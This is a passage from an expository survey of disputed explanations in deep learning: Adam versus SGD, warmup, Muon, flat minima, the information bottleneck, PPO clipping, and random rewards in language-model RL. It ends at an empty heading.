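Class imbalance does not easily explain this result either. The mix of common and rare tokens was about the same at batch sizes 64 and 1,024. With large batches SGD lagged most on rare tokens, as the imbalance account predicts, but with small batches it did not. Another proposal attributes the gap to differences in curvature between the parts of a transformer. Its proponents say curvature at the start of training predicts whether SGD will do well, so this account cannot by itself explain a gap that depends on batch size.

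Srećković and colleagues also combined Adam and SGD at batch size 1,024. Updates with Adam's direction and SGD's length performed about as well as Adam, while the reverse combination performed about as badly as SGD. So shortening SGD's steps is not enough to close the gap with Adam.

Their explanation again uses sign descent as a stand-in for Adam. Suppose the true gradient for a weight is 0.1 and the noise from a single example has a standard deviation of 1. With a batch of one, the estimated gradient has the right sign about 54% of the time, so right and wrong moves nearly cancel and the average progress is 8% of a full step. With a batch of 100, the sign is right about 84% of the time and average progress rises to 68%. At a fixed learning rate η, SGD's average step is 0.1η for both batch sizes, so larger batches speed up sign descent but not SGD.

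Part of the effect comes from the number of steps. With the amount of text fixed, training at batch size 1,024 takes only a sixteenth as many steps as at batch size 64, and SGD caught up considerably when it trained for longer. Batch size is also a condition on which Adam's advantage depends, not a mediator, because switching from SGD to Adam does not change it. A full explanation would still need to include what Adam does change.

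### A controlled comparison

Researchers developed most of these explanations in language modelling, where Adam's lead over SGD was large and where imbalanced text, transformers and large batches usually occur together. Zhang, Islamov and colleagues (2026) varied these factors separately in *Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam-SGD Gap*, training transformers and other networks on web text, photographs, the human genome and molecules.

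A badly chosen learning rate can make either optimizer look poor, so for each combination of network, data and batch size the team searched a grid of learning rates and momentum values, then compared the best SGD and Adam runs by final training loss. One language model with 50 million weights took 200 training runs. In most experiments the team set β₁ equal to β₂, so that Adam had no more settings to tune than SGD. Both optimizers usually had the same gradient clipping and the same learning-rate schedule, with warmup over the first 10% of steps followed by decay to zero. The main experiments left out weight decay, a common addition that pulls weights towards zero, but the team saw the same trend when it repeated some of them with weight decay.

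Human DNA provides a test of whether class imbalance explains Adam's advantage over SGD, because its four bases are nearly equally common. The team trained a transformer to predict DNA one letter at a time, using five tokens, one for each base and one for unsequenced positions. At batch size 256, SGD still finished with a loss about 11% higher than Adam's. Grouping the letters into longer units produced vocabularies of 257 and 4,097 tokens whose frequencies followed the familiar 1/k pattern, and SGD again did worse than Adam. SGD's error was also about 20% higher than Adam's on a task with no classes, predicting a numerical property of molecules.

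Imbalance was not always enough to produce a large gap either. The team first reproduced the 2024 result by training an image transformer on imbalanced ImageNet photographs, and found a gap of 0.183 in training loss. When they updated the architecture and added gradient clipping, the gap fell to 0.012, and SGD was ahead for most of training. These results narrow the class-imbalance explanation. Rare classes can slow SGD down, but how much depends on the network and the training recipe.

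Other explanations attribute Adam's advantage over SGD to *attention*, the operation by which a transformer combines information from different tokens. The team replaced the attention layers in a language model with convolutions, which combine nearby tokens using fixed learned weights. At batch size 1,024, SGD's loss was about 8% above Adam's with attention and about 10% above it without, so the gap does not require attention. Transformers also don't always show the gap. In an image transformer trained at batch size 256 on ImageNet-21K, a set of photographs in many thousands of classes, SGD's final loss was about 12% lower than Adam's.

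Smaller design choices mattered too. On the same photographs at batch size 1,024, SGD's loss was 13.0% below Adam's in a ResNet50. Replacing batch normalization with layer normalization cut SGD's lead to 7.3%. Then replacing the function that sets negative numbers to zero with GeLU, a smoother version, put Adam ahead by 0.5%. Also changing the convolutions raised Adam's lead to 11.9%. None of the three changes put Adam ahead on its own, so we can't divide the gap into a share for each component.

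In the language model, the team trained some layers with Adam and the rest with SGD. Using Adam only for the output layer, which turns activations into a score for each token, removed 69% of the gap between SGD and Adam. Using it for the input layer alone removed 33%, and for the normalization layers alone about 10%. When all three used Adam, training the remaining layers with SGD raised the loss by only 1%.

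The most general pattern was that, with the number of training examples fixed, larger batches improved Adam's performance relative to SGD's. In most settings, SGD did better below a certain *crossover batch size* and Adam did better above it. The crossover batch size was much larger for photographs than for text. Not every setting showed a crossover. Adam led on the genome even at a batch size of 1, while SGD still led at 65,536 for a ResNet50 on ImageNet-21K.

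SGD's lead at small batch sizes also depends partly on the tuning protocol. When the team tuned β₁ and β₂ separately on text, Adam roughly matched SGD at batch sizes 1 and 16. This required a β₂ very close to 1, and the team attributes the match to Adam behaving essentially like SGD at that setting.

The team also models the crossover mathematically, using sign descent as a simple substitute for Adam. On a simple quadratic loss, the result depends on r, the sum of the curvatures in all directions divided by the largest curvature. With 1,000 weights, SGD should do better than sign descent at every batch size if r is above 10. If r is below 10, either sign descent does better at every batch size or there is a crossover. For example, r is about 2 if one direction has curvature 100 and the other 999 have curvature 0.1, and it is 1,000 if all directions have equal curvature.

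This model fits all three patterns the team observed, but they assigned experiments to its categories after seeing which optimizer won. Estimating r first and then predicting the winner would be a stronger test. The model does rule out one outcome, in which Adam wins at small batch sizes and SGD wins at large ones, and a clear example of that would count against it.

### Warmup

Explanations of learning-rate warmup have a similar history. In *On the Variance of the Adaptive Learning Rate and Beyond*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2019) trained a transformer to translate German into English with Adam. The training loss fell below 3 with warmup but stayed around 10 without it. They argued that early in training Adam has seen too few gradients to estimate v well, so the factor 1/√v, which sets each weight's step, has a very large variance. In their explanation, warmup helps by keeping steps small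 until the estimate improves.

To test this, they let Adam collect gradients for 2,000 steps before it changed any weights, and training then succeeded without warmup. They also built an optimizer, RAdam, which scales each step by a factor derived from their estimate of the variance.

Ma and Yarats (2019), in *On the Adequacy of Untuned Warmup for Adaptive Optimization*, pointed out that RAdam's factor depends only on the step number and β₂, not on the gradients. For ordinary settings, RAdam is four steps of SGD with momentum followed by Adam with a fixed warmup schedule. They also found a problem with Liu and colleagues' theory. Under its assumptions, the variance of 1/√v is infinite on the first step, but every weight moves by exactly η because m and √v have the same size and cancel. So a huge variance in 1/√v does not have to make the updates erratic.

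Ma and Yarats instead blamed the size of Adam's early updates. In a simulation that started at a minimum of the loss, where a good optimizer should hardly move, Adam's typical update began at the learning rate, η, and took about 40 steps to fall to 0.16η. They proposed replacing RAdam with a linear increase in the learning rate over 2/(1 − β₂) steps, or 2,000 steps for the usual β₂ of 0.999. With common settings, a ResNet50 reached an error of 28.3% on ImageNet with this rule and 28.4% with RAdam. *Ranger21* (2021) switched from RAdam to the same rule and reported similar behaviour.

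RAdam's success therefore doesn't particularly support the variance account. But it is less clear how the update-size account would explain Liu and colleagues' other experiment, in which collecting gradients in advance was enough to make training work.

*Analyzing & Reducing the Need for Learning Rate Warmup in GPT Training* (2024) adds that the size of Adam's updates also depends on whether successive gradients point the same way. If they do, the running average of the gradients (m) stays large, while the running average of their squares (v) is the same either way. The paper tests the role of large early updates by modifying the optimizer to control their size directly.

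*Why Warmup the Learning Rate?* (Kalra and Barkeshli, 2024) proposed that warmup works through sharpness, an explanation that also applies to SGD. Sharpness is the same quantity that caused problems for the smoothness account of batch normalization. (Whether low sharpness also helps a network generalize is a separate dispute.) If warmup raises the learning rate slightly above the stability limit of 2 divided by the sharpness, the steps overshoot and the loss rises for a while, but the network tends to end up in a flatter region where the higher rate is stable. A sudden jump to a much higher rate can ruin training. For Adam, the relevant quantity is sharpness after the optimizer has rescaled each weight.

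In their experiments, warmup helped mainly by allowing a higher final learning rate, and longer warmup at the same final rate added little. Adam's rescaled sharpness also started high when batches were large, which is hard to explain by a shortage of gradient samples. If the account is right, networks that start in a flat region should gain little from warmup, which can be tested. The account also led to a new starting value for v that gave similar benefits.

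The length of warmup doesn't always matter much. *Full Fine-Tuning is not the Problem* (2026) studies adapting CLIP, an image-and-text model, to new tasks from a few examples, a setting in which SGD beats Adam. With Adam and a constant learning rate after warmup, the score was 74.4% when warmup took 5% of training and 74.7% when it took 20%. Decaying the rate after warmup raised both scores to about 76.3%.

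### Muon

A newer optimizer called Muon has started another round of explanations. Many of a network's weights form matrices, and Muon treats each matrix as a whole, whereas Adam rescales every weight separately. The momentum for a weight matrix can be written as

M = UΣVᵀ

where U and V contain directions and Σ contains the *singular values*, which measure how strongly the update acts along each direction. Muon replaces M with UVᵀ, which sets all the singular values to 1. This is called *orthogonalization*. If two directions have strengths of 100 and 1, ordinary momentum moves the weights 100 times as far along the first, and Muon moves them equally far along both. Computing U and V exactly would be slow, so Muon approximates the result with repeated matrix multiplications.

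*Preconditioning Benefits of Spectral Orthogonalization in Muon* (2026) reports that Muon set speed records on small benchmarks, and that later work on models with billions of weights found it about twice as efficient as AdamW, the usual version of Adam with weight decay. The paper attributes Muon's advantage to orthogonalization, as does *Spectral Flattening Is All Muon Needs* (2026), which argues that equal singular values affect the highest stable learning rate and how fast training converges. It also cites a benchmark in which Muon's gains depended on model size and tuning.

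Qi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Delving into Muon and Beyond*, are more sceptical. They raised the update's singular values to a power p, so that p = 1 leaves it unchanged and p = 0 fully orthogonalizes it. With p = ½, singular values of 100 and 1 become 10 and 1. They tested four values of p on both ordinary momentum and Adam's rescaled updates, tuning learning rates separately and leaving out weight decay and other stabilizing tricks. Orthogonalizing ordinary momentum, which gives Muon, made it far more stable, but Muon did not consistently beat Adam. Orthogonalizing Adam's updates did not improve on Adam either, and flattening them only partially seemed to work better. Perhaps much of what orthogonalization adds to SGD is control over step sizes, which Adam already has.

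Others accept Muon's advantage but look for a more specific cause. *Spectral Allocation* (2026) attributes the advantage to better use of the many weaker directions, which a few strong ones would otherwise dominate. It cites a study in which removing the weakest directions from Muon's update made the optimizer markedly worse. *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026) tests what fraction of the directions Muon has to equalize to keep its benefits. *Spectral Allocation* also describes a study that attributes the advantage to curvature instead. According to that study, Muon spreads its update more evenly over steep and shallow directions of the loss, so less of the update is lost to overshooting.

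These last accounts are difficult to tell apart because the same study found that the directions in which the gradient is strong closely match those in which the loss is steep. Equalizing the singular values therefore also balances the update across curvatures. To separate the accounts, researchers could build one optimizer that balances the update across steep and shallow directions without equalizing the singular values, and another that does the reverse, then compare both with Muon and a well-tuned Adam at several model and batch sizes. If only the first kept Muon's lead over Adam, the curvature account would be right, and orthogonalization would just be a convenient way to balance the update. If only the second kept it, orthogonalization itself would explain the lead. If Muon had no lead over the well-tuned Adam, there would be no advantage to explain.

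## Do flat minima or compressed representations explain why networks generalize?

Explanations of Adam and warmup mostly concern how well training lowers the loss on the training data. They don't explain why the trained network also works on new data (*generalization*). A large network can fit its training examples in many ways, including by memorizing them, so something must make training favour the ways that also work on new data. One proposal is that training finds flat regions of the loss surface, and another is that the network's layers discard information they don't need.

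### Small batches and flat minima

A *minimum* is a setting of the weights from which no small change lowers the loss. It is flat if small changes barely raise the loss, and sharp if they raise it steeply.

The usual argument for flat minima is that the loss surface for new data should look like the one for the training data, but slightly shifted. In a valley with curvature s, a shift of distance d raises the loss by ½sd². For a shift of 0.1, the loss rises by 0.01 if the curvature is 2, but by 0.5 if it is 100. Another argument, which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber gave in the 1990s, is that the weights at a flat minimum need little precision, so the network can be described briefly, and simple models tend to generalize. According to *Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation* (2026), they added that the minimum should be equally flat for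 every weight.

Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016), in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, used this idea to explain why networks trained with small batches often generalize better. They trained each of six networks both with batches of 256 examples and with batches containing a tenth of the training data. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, one network had a training accuracy above 99% either way, but its test accuracy was 63.1% with small batches and 57.8% with large ones. To measure sharpness, they searched a small box around the final weights for the largest rise in loss. The resulting score was about 13 for small batches and 422 for large ones. They suggested that the noise in small-batch gradients pushes the weights out of sharp minima.

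According to this explanation, small batches improve test accuracy by leading to flatter minima. The experiments show that all three go together, but not that flatness causes the better accuracy. In one of the team's own results, data augmentation and some other remedies narrowed the accuracy gap for large batches even though the minima stayed relatively sharp, which counts against flatness as the cause.

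*Train longer, generalize better* (2017) offered a rival explanation. For a fixed number of passes through the data, larger batches mean fewer updates. The survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021) reports the finding that this shortage of updates causes the gap, and that adjusting the number of updates can remove it completely. Keskar and colleagues had trained until the loss stopped improving, but further updates might still have helped.

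### Two networks with the same outputs

In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) raised a more basic objection, which a network with only two weights can illustrate. The network multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂. If the right output for an input of 1 is 1, the loss is

L(w₁, w₂) = ½(w₁w₂ − 1)²

The weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both have a loss of 0, and they give the same output for every input. But the loss surface around them is very different. Wherever w₁w₂ = 1, the second derivatives of the loss form the matrix

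H = [[w₂², 1], [1, w₁²]]

The curvature is 0 in one direction, because moving along the curve w₁w₂ = 1 leaves the loss unchanged. In the steepest direction it is w₁² + w₂², which is 2 at (1, 1), 100.01 at (10, 0.1) and just over 10,000 at (100, 0.01). Adding 0.1 to w₂ raises the loss to 0.005 from (1, 1) and to 0.5 from (10, 0.1).

Test accuracy can't depend on this difference in sharpness, since the networks give identical answers. Dinh and colleagues proved that the same thing happens in networks with the common function that sets negative numbers to zero. Multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 doesn't change the output. Every minimum with some curvature therefore has arbitrarily sharp equivalents. Measuring the volume of the low-loss region doesn't help, because by that definition every minimum is infinitely flat. Dinh and colleagues call this a problem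 of non-identifiability, a term that also applies when several circuits fit a behaviour equally well.

They did not find the same problem with Keskar and colleagues' second measure, which searches only a random subset of directions. Large batches also led to sharper minima by that measure.

Sharpness still matters for training because it limits the learning rate. Training is stable only at learning rates below 2 divided by the sharpness, which is 1 at (1, 1) but only 0.02 at (10, 0.1). This limit depends on the weights themselves and not just on the function they compute, which alone determines generalization.

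Defenders of flat minima have two main replies. *Eliminating Sharp Minima from SGD with Truncated Heavy-tailed Noise* (2021) calls such counterexamples pathological and says sharpness tracks test error in practice, citing a comparison of more than 40 measures in which sharpness was among the best predictors. Engineers don't normally multiply one layer by 100 and divide the next by 100, but if the explanation holds only for the networks that training usually reaches, its supporters need to say what is special about those networks.

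The other reply is to redefine sharpness. *Adaptive sharpness* lets each weight move in proportion to its size. In the two-weight example, this multiplies each entry of H by the sizes of the two weights it refers to. Every entry becomes 1 at both points, so the largest curvature is 2 at both.

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, tested whether the improved measure, adaptive sharpness, predicts generalization in modern networks. Among 56 image transformers trained on ImageNet, its correlation with test error was close to zero or negative. Sharpness was more closely related to training settings such as the learning rate. In several experiments, sharper networks did better on data unlike the training data.

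The learning rate could make flatness correlate with generalization even if flatness does not itself improve generalization. *Flatness and Generalization* (2026) describes theory in which training with large steps can settle stably only in flat minima. If a higher learning rate also improves generalization for some other reason, flatness and good test accuracy will appear together. In a setting where a higher rate hurts generalization, the correlation will reverse.

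### Sharpness-aware minimization

A correlation between flatness and accuracy is weaker evidence than an experiment that changes flatness on purpose. Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, introduced a training method, SAM, that tries to do this. Instead of the loss at the current weights w, it minimizes the worst loss nearby:

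minimize over w: max L(w + ε), for all ε with ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ

Finding the exact worst point would be slow, so SAM takes one step uphill. It computes the gradient g at the original weights w, moves temporarily to w + ρg/‖g‖, computes a second gradient there, and uses it to update w. If g is (3, 4) and ρ is 0.05, the temporary move is (0.03, 0.04).

With the strongest data augmentation, SAM lowered a wide ResNet's error from 2.2% to 1.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 16.1% to 12.8% on CIFAR-100. Because SAM needs two gradients per update, Foret and colleagues also ran ordinary training for twice as many passes through the data and compared SAM with the better of the two ordinary results.

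The original motivation for sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) was a theorem that bounds the loss on new data by the worst training loss nearby, plus a term that grows with the size of the weights. *Towards Understanding Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2022) showed that this theorem does not explain SAM's success. Its proof is actually about random changes to the weights, and training with random changes barely helped. Computing SAM's uphill step from the loss on all the training data, which is the sharpness that most earlier work had measured, didn't help much either. Accuracy rose substantially only when SAM computed that step from a small batch of 128 examples. Extending the theorem to the small-batch version would give it the loosest bound of the three, so the theorem would wrongly predict that this version generalizes worst.

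Even when sharpness is measured on small batches, the flatter minimum does not always generalize better. Andriushchenko and Flammarion compared networks that all had zero training error. At a given batch size, SAM found flatter minima than ordinary training, and they generalized better. But SAM with batches of 1,024 found a flatter minimum than ordinary training with batches of 128 and did worse on new images, with an error of 6.80% against 6.17% on CIFAR-10 and 28.31% against 25.06% on CIFAR-100. They also ruled out a more accurate uphill step and a side effect of batch normalization as reasons why small batches matter. They suspect that SAM steers training towards better solutions in a way that sharpness captures only some of the time.

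Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, studied a task simple enough for proofs. Each input is a list of 1s and −1s, and the right answer is the product of the first two numbers. In the experiments, each list had 30 numbers and the training set had 100 examples. They asked whether all of the flattest networks that fit the training data generalize, and whether SAM finds one that does. The answers depended on small details of a two-layer network. A *bias* is a learned constant that the network adds to a neuron's weighted sum.

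| Network | Do all the flattest minima generalize? | Does SAM generalize? |
|---|---|---|
| No bias | Yes | Yes |
| Simplified batch normalization | Yes | Yes |
| With bias | No | No |
| Simplified layer normalization | No | Yes |

The network without a bias and the one with batch normalization fit the flat-minima explanation. (The proof for batch normalization needs an extra condition on the training data.)

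If the hidden neurons have bias terms, each one can respond to only a single training example. A network with one such neuron per example fits the training data perfectly and outputs 0 for nearly every new input. Wen and colleagues proved that this memorizing network is as flat as any network that fits the data. In their experiment, SAM reached a flatter minimum than gradient descent with weight decay but generalized much worse.

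Layer normalization is the strangest case. Here too, the flattest networks include some that memorize and some that generalize. Wen and colleagues had expected SAM to fail whenever such memorizing networks exist, but it generalized almost perfectly. Flatness therefore cannot explain why SAM found a network that generalizes.

### Is some kind of flatness necessary?

These results don't rule out the weaker claim that a network needs a certain kind of flatness to generalize well, even if flatness alone is not enough.

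*Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (Fan, Sandlund and Ko, 2025) compares networks trained on different amounts of data. A network trained on all 60,000 digits in MNIST also fits a sample of 600 of them. On the loss surface for that sample, it sits in a sharper minimum than a network trained only on the sample, yet it recognizes new digits far better. Adding wrongly labelled examples to the training data instead led to minima that were both sharper and worse at generalizing. So whether flatter minima generalize better or worse depends on how the networks being compared were found. Fan and colleagues still think that flat minima generalize better than most sharp ones on the same loss surface. The exceptions are a few excellent sharp minima that training is unlikely to find without more data.

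In *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025) defended the weaker claim by adding a term to the training loss that pushed the network away from flat solutions. They used *relative flatness*, which combines the curvature in one layer with the size of that layer's weights so that rescaling the weights doesn't change the measure. Validation accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed around 60%, compared with about 78% at best. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, it was 38% instead of 43%. Accuracy recovered when they removed the term. They also note that encouraging extra flatness brings little benefit, perhaps because ordinary training already finds flat enough solutions.

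This is much better evidence than a correlation, provided that the term changed flatness and did not harm the network in some other way. But Han and colleagues did not use relative flatness itself, which is expensive to compute in large networks. They used an upper bound for the last layer. For a single example, it is

‖W‖² × ‖h‖² × (1 − ‖p‖²)

where W is the last layer's weights, h is the activations it receives, and p is the list of predicted probabilities.

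Opazo (2026) showed in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* that this bound has its own version of the rescaling problem. The predicted probabilities depend only on the differences between the class scores. For two classes with weights 1 and −1, and h = 1, the bound is about 0.42. Adding 10 to both weights changes the scores from 1 and −1 to 11 and 9. Their difference, the probabilities and exact relative flatness stay the same, but the bound rises to about 42. A term that rewards a high bound can therefore make the weights grow in a direction that doesn't affect the predictions.

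Opazo made 45 pairs of networks with identical predictions but bounds that differed by a factor of 100. After one training step with Han and colleagues' term, the predictions in every pair diverged. They did not diverge when Opazo first removed the irrelevant part of the weights. The factor of 100 is artificial, since in full CIFAR-10 networks the irrelevant part initially raised the bound by only 10 to 12%. However, training with the term can make that part grow out of control.

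Opazo's longer CIFAR-10 runs reproduced the main effect. Accuracy was about 11 percentage points lower with the term and recovered when the term was removed. So the term suppresses generalization, but whether it does so by reducing flatness is unclear. Experiments with the corrected bound and with exact relative flatness did not settle whether flatness is necessary.

Researchers still disagreed in 2026 about how flatness relates to generalization. *Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) says the rescaling objection casts significant doubt on flatness as a predictor of generalization. *Closed-Form Steepest Descent Direction toward Flat Minima* (2026) acknowledges the objection but points to many reports of practical gains from seeking flat minima. Those gains are good reasons to use SAM, but they don't show why it works. The general claim that networks generalize because training finds flat minima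 is refuted, because some of the flattest networks memorize and some sharp ones generalize. Researchers still dispute whether generalization requires a better-defined kind of flatness.

### Fitting, then compressing

The *information bottleneck* account uses a different mediator, the amount of information a layer keeps about its input. *Mutual information* measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For example, it takes 3 bits to name the result of an eight-sided die roll. Learning only that the result is even leaves four possibilities, or 2 bits, so that fact carries 1 bit of information about the roll.

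For a layer's activations T and the network's input X, the formula is

I(T; X) = H(T) − H(T | X)

where H(T) is the uncertainty about the activations, and H(T | X) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the input.

Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Naftali Tishby tested the account in 2017 on a small network whose inputs were lists of 12 binary digits. The network had to sort them into two equally common classes. If all 4,096 possible inputs are equally likely, the input contains 12 bits and the class label Y contains 1. A layer that remembered everything would have 12 bits about the input. An ideal layer would keep only the 1 bit needed for the answer. More generally, the account says that a good layer makes the following quantity small:

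I(T; X) − β I(T; Y)

The number β sets how much keeping information about the label matters compared with discarding information about the input.

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby estimated how much information the layers held about the input and the label throughout training, and reported two phases. During *fitting*, the layers gained information about both. During *compression*, they lost information about the input while still gaining information about the label. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby proposed that networks generalize because compression removes irrelevant detail.

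Their network used tanh, which levels off at both ends. In 2018 Andrew Saxe and colleagues repeated the experiment with ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, and found fitting but no compression. ReLU networks perform about as well as tanh networks, so if the measurements were right, networks do not generally need compression to generalize.

The measurements were a problem for both sides. A trained network normally produces the same activations whenever it receives the same input. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell, 2019) explains that when the activations vary continuously, their true mutual information with the input is infinite. With a finite list of 4,096 inputs, it stays at 12 bits as long as no two inputs produce exactly the same activations. The true value doesn't show gradual compression in either case.

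To get a number that changes, researchers add noise to the activations or sort them into bins and treat all values in a bin as equal. The result then depends on the bins. Suppose eight inputs give a tanh neuron eight values, each in a different bin, so the neuron appears to carry 3 bits. If its weights grow during training, its outputs move towards −1 and 1. Once four values are in the lowest bin and four in the highest, the neuron appears to carry only 1 bit, even though all eight values are still different.

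The bins that Saxe and colleagues used had a different weakness. They ran from zero to the largest activation any neuron reached during training. Chelombiev and colleagues found that maximum activations could differ by a factor of up to 100 between layers and stages of training. If a layer's activations were small, they could all fall into the lowest bin, which would hide any compression there.

They tried two fixes. One set new bins for each layer at each stage, so that every bin held the same number of distinct values. The other added noise in proportion to the layer's largest activation. The two methods gave similar results, and both showed compression in some of the networks that were supposed to have none. Other networks, which differed only in their random starting weights, showed only fitting or neither phase. The average over 50 starts showed little compression or fitting. Several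 other activation functions that do not flatten out at both ends did produce compression on average.

This result corrected the claim that compression needs a function like tanh, but it did not show that compression explains generalization. Compression correlated significantly with accuracy only in the output layer, not in the hidden layers. That correlation may mean little, because an output layer that confidently gives the right class has already discarded nearly everything else about the input. Penalizing large weights increased compression and prevented overfitting, but the penalty could have caused both effects separately.

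The evidence comes from networks with at most ten neurons in a hidden layer. It shows that networks this small don't have to compress their hidden layers to generalize. It leaves open whether compression contributes to generalization in larger networks, and the answer would again depend on how researchers measure compression.

### An undefined mediator and a single setting

One problem with both explanations is that the mediator was not well defined. Sharpness can change without changing what the network computes, and measured compression can change with the width of the bins used to measure it. Researchers can't hold sharpness or compression fixed until they decide what counts as the same value.

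Even with a perfectly defined mediator, researchers can still mistake a result from one setting for a general law. The two phases appeared clearly with tanh, but not reliably with other activation functions. Flatness predicted generalization in a two-layer network without a bias, but not after Wen and colleagues added one.

Improving the measures of sharpness and compression did not make their results consistent. Adaptive sharpness gives the same value to networks that differ only in the scale of their weights, but its correlation with test error changes from setting to setting. Better estimators made compression easier to compare between networks, but the measured compression varied from one random initialization to the next.

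## Why can random rewards improve a language model's mathematics scores?

The explanations so far concern networks trained on examples with right answers. In *reinforcement learning*, a model instead tries actions and receives a *reward*, a number for how well it did. In 2025, researchers found that some language models got much better scores on mathematics problems even when a coin toss decided the reward. One proposed explanation involves *clipping*, a rule from an older method called PPO. Researchers had already disputed whether clipping explains why PPO itself works.

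### The clipping rule in PPO

In Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the network is a *policy*, which gives every possible action a probability. PPO collects experience with the current policy and then takes many gradient steps on it. The further the policy moves from the one that collected the experience, the less reliable that experience becomes. PPO therefore tracks a ratio for each action:

ρ = new probability / old probability

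The *advantage* Â measures how much better the action turned out than expected. PPO maximizes the average of

min(ρÂ, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × Â)

where "clip" moves any ρ outside the range to the nearest end of it. A common value for ε is 0.2. If a good action had probability 0.5, raising it to 0.6 increases the objective, but going higher brings no further benefit.

The usual explanation is that clipping improves training by keeping the new policy close to the old one. TRPO, an older method, keeps the policies close with an explicit limit that takes more computation. PPO, which uses clipping, tended to score higher than TRPO, and people attributed the improvement to clipping.

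Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* that the standard PPO code also contained nine smaller changes that the PPO paper barely mentioned or left out. These included rescaling rewards, choosing the starting weights differently and lowering Adam's learning rate over time. The team tested clipping and the smaller changes separately on three simulated robots, training at least 80 agents for each average score.

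| Method | Clipping | Extras | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Yes | Yes | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO without extras | Yes | No | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| PPO without clipping | No | Yes | 2,867 | 2,371 | 831 |
| TRPO | No | No | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| TRPO with extras | No | Yes | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |

Without clipping, PPO did clearly worse on Walker2d but about as well on Hopper and Humanoid. Without the extras, PPO did worse on all three. Adding the extras to TRPO closed about half of its gap to PPO on Walker2d and 90% on Hopper, and put it well ahead of PPO on Humanoid. The comparison somewhat favours PPO without clipping, because the team searched for the best extras for that version but used a fixed set for standard PPO.

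In the team's runs, the largest ratios also consistently exceeded the limit that clipping was meant to enforce. Every ratio is exactly 1 at the start of an update, where the clip has no effect, so the first step can overshoot. The average difference between successive policies did stay small, but it changed differently with the extras than without them. These results narrow the original explanation. Clipping seems to help on some tasks, but the extras account for more of PPO's lead over TRPO.

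### A coin toss instead of a checker

*Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* trains language models on problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes several responses to a problem, and each response gets a reward of 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. GRPO, a popular relative of PPO, keeps the clipping rule but computes the advantage by comparing each response with the others in its group:

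Âᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If 4 of 16 responses are correct, each correct one has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes the tokens in the correct responses more likely and those in the wrong responses less likely.

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, replaced the checker with worse and worse signals. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba. Before this training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems. Rewarding correct answers added 29.1 points, and random rewards added 21.4. Rewarding responses that matched a chosen wrong answer added 24.1 points, and rewarding any response that put its answer in a box added 13.8. But random rewards did little for Llama 3 and OLMo 2, two other families of language models, and sometimes made them worse.

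When rewards are random and most of the rewarded responses are correct, most of the penalized responses are correct too. The two effects cancel on average, so something else must make the updates favour good answers.

### Habits that clipping strengthens

Shao and colleagues suspected that the clip was responsible. Once a token's probability rises past the upper limit, the clip removes further upward pushes but leaves downward ones. Once it falls below the lower limit, the clip removes further downward pushes but leaves upward ones. A token with probability 0.9 has a lower limit of 0.72 and an upper limit of 1.08, which no probability can reach, so clipping can only push it up. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* connects this with an earlier observation that the upper limit restricts how far the probabilities of unlikely tokens can rise.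 For example, a token with probability 0.01 reaches its upper limit at 0.012.

If this is right, random rewards should strengthen whatever a model already tends to do, and its scores should rise if that habit leads to correct answers. Before training with random rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code and had to guess the output. These answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others. With random rewards, the share of answers with code eventually reached 95.6%.

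The team also induced the coding habit directly by forcing answers to begin with a sentence about using Python. This raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 15 points but lowered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's by 21.6. When answers containing code received no reward, rewarding boxed answers no longer helped. But rewarding wrong answers still worked as well as before on MATH-500, so code can't be the only useful habit.

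A rough calculation also suggests that using code more often accounts for only about half of the gain from random rewards. If answers with and without code kept their original accuracies, raising the share of answers with code to 95.6% would bring the total score to about 59.5%.

Shao and colleagues tested the clip by removing its effect in three different ways. Random rewards raised scores by about 21 points with clipping but produced no reliable improvement without it. The runs without clipping varied greatly with the random seed, though, and some improved by chance. In June 2025, the team left "the exact mechanism" for future work. They were firmer in the abstract of a February 2026 revision, presenting the clipping bias as the explanation and adding that gains from random rewards need not reflect real improvements in ability.

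Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found some evidence for the bias. In their experiments with random rewards, scores stayed flat under two simpler reinforcement learning methods, while PPO and GRPO could move them considerably in either direction. On a small choice problem without a language model, GRPO drifted towards the options that were more likely at the start, and a basic method did not. These results make the bias plausible, but scores can also fall, which is a reason to distrust any single successful run.

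### Problems the model had seen before

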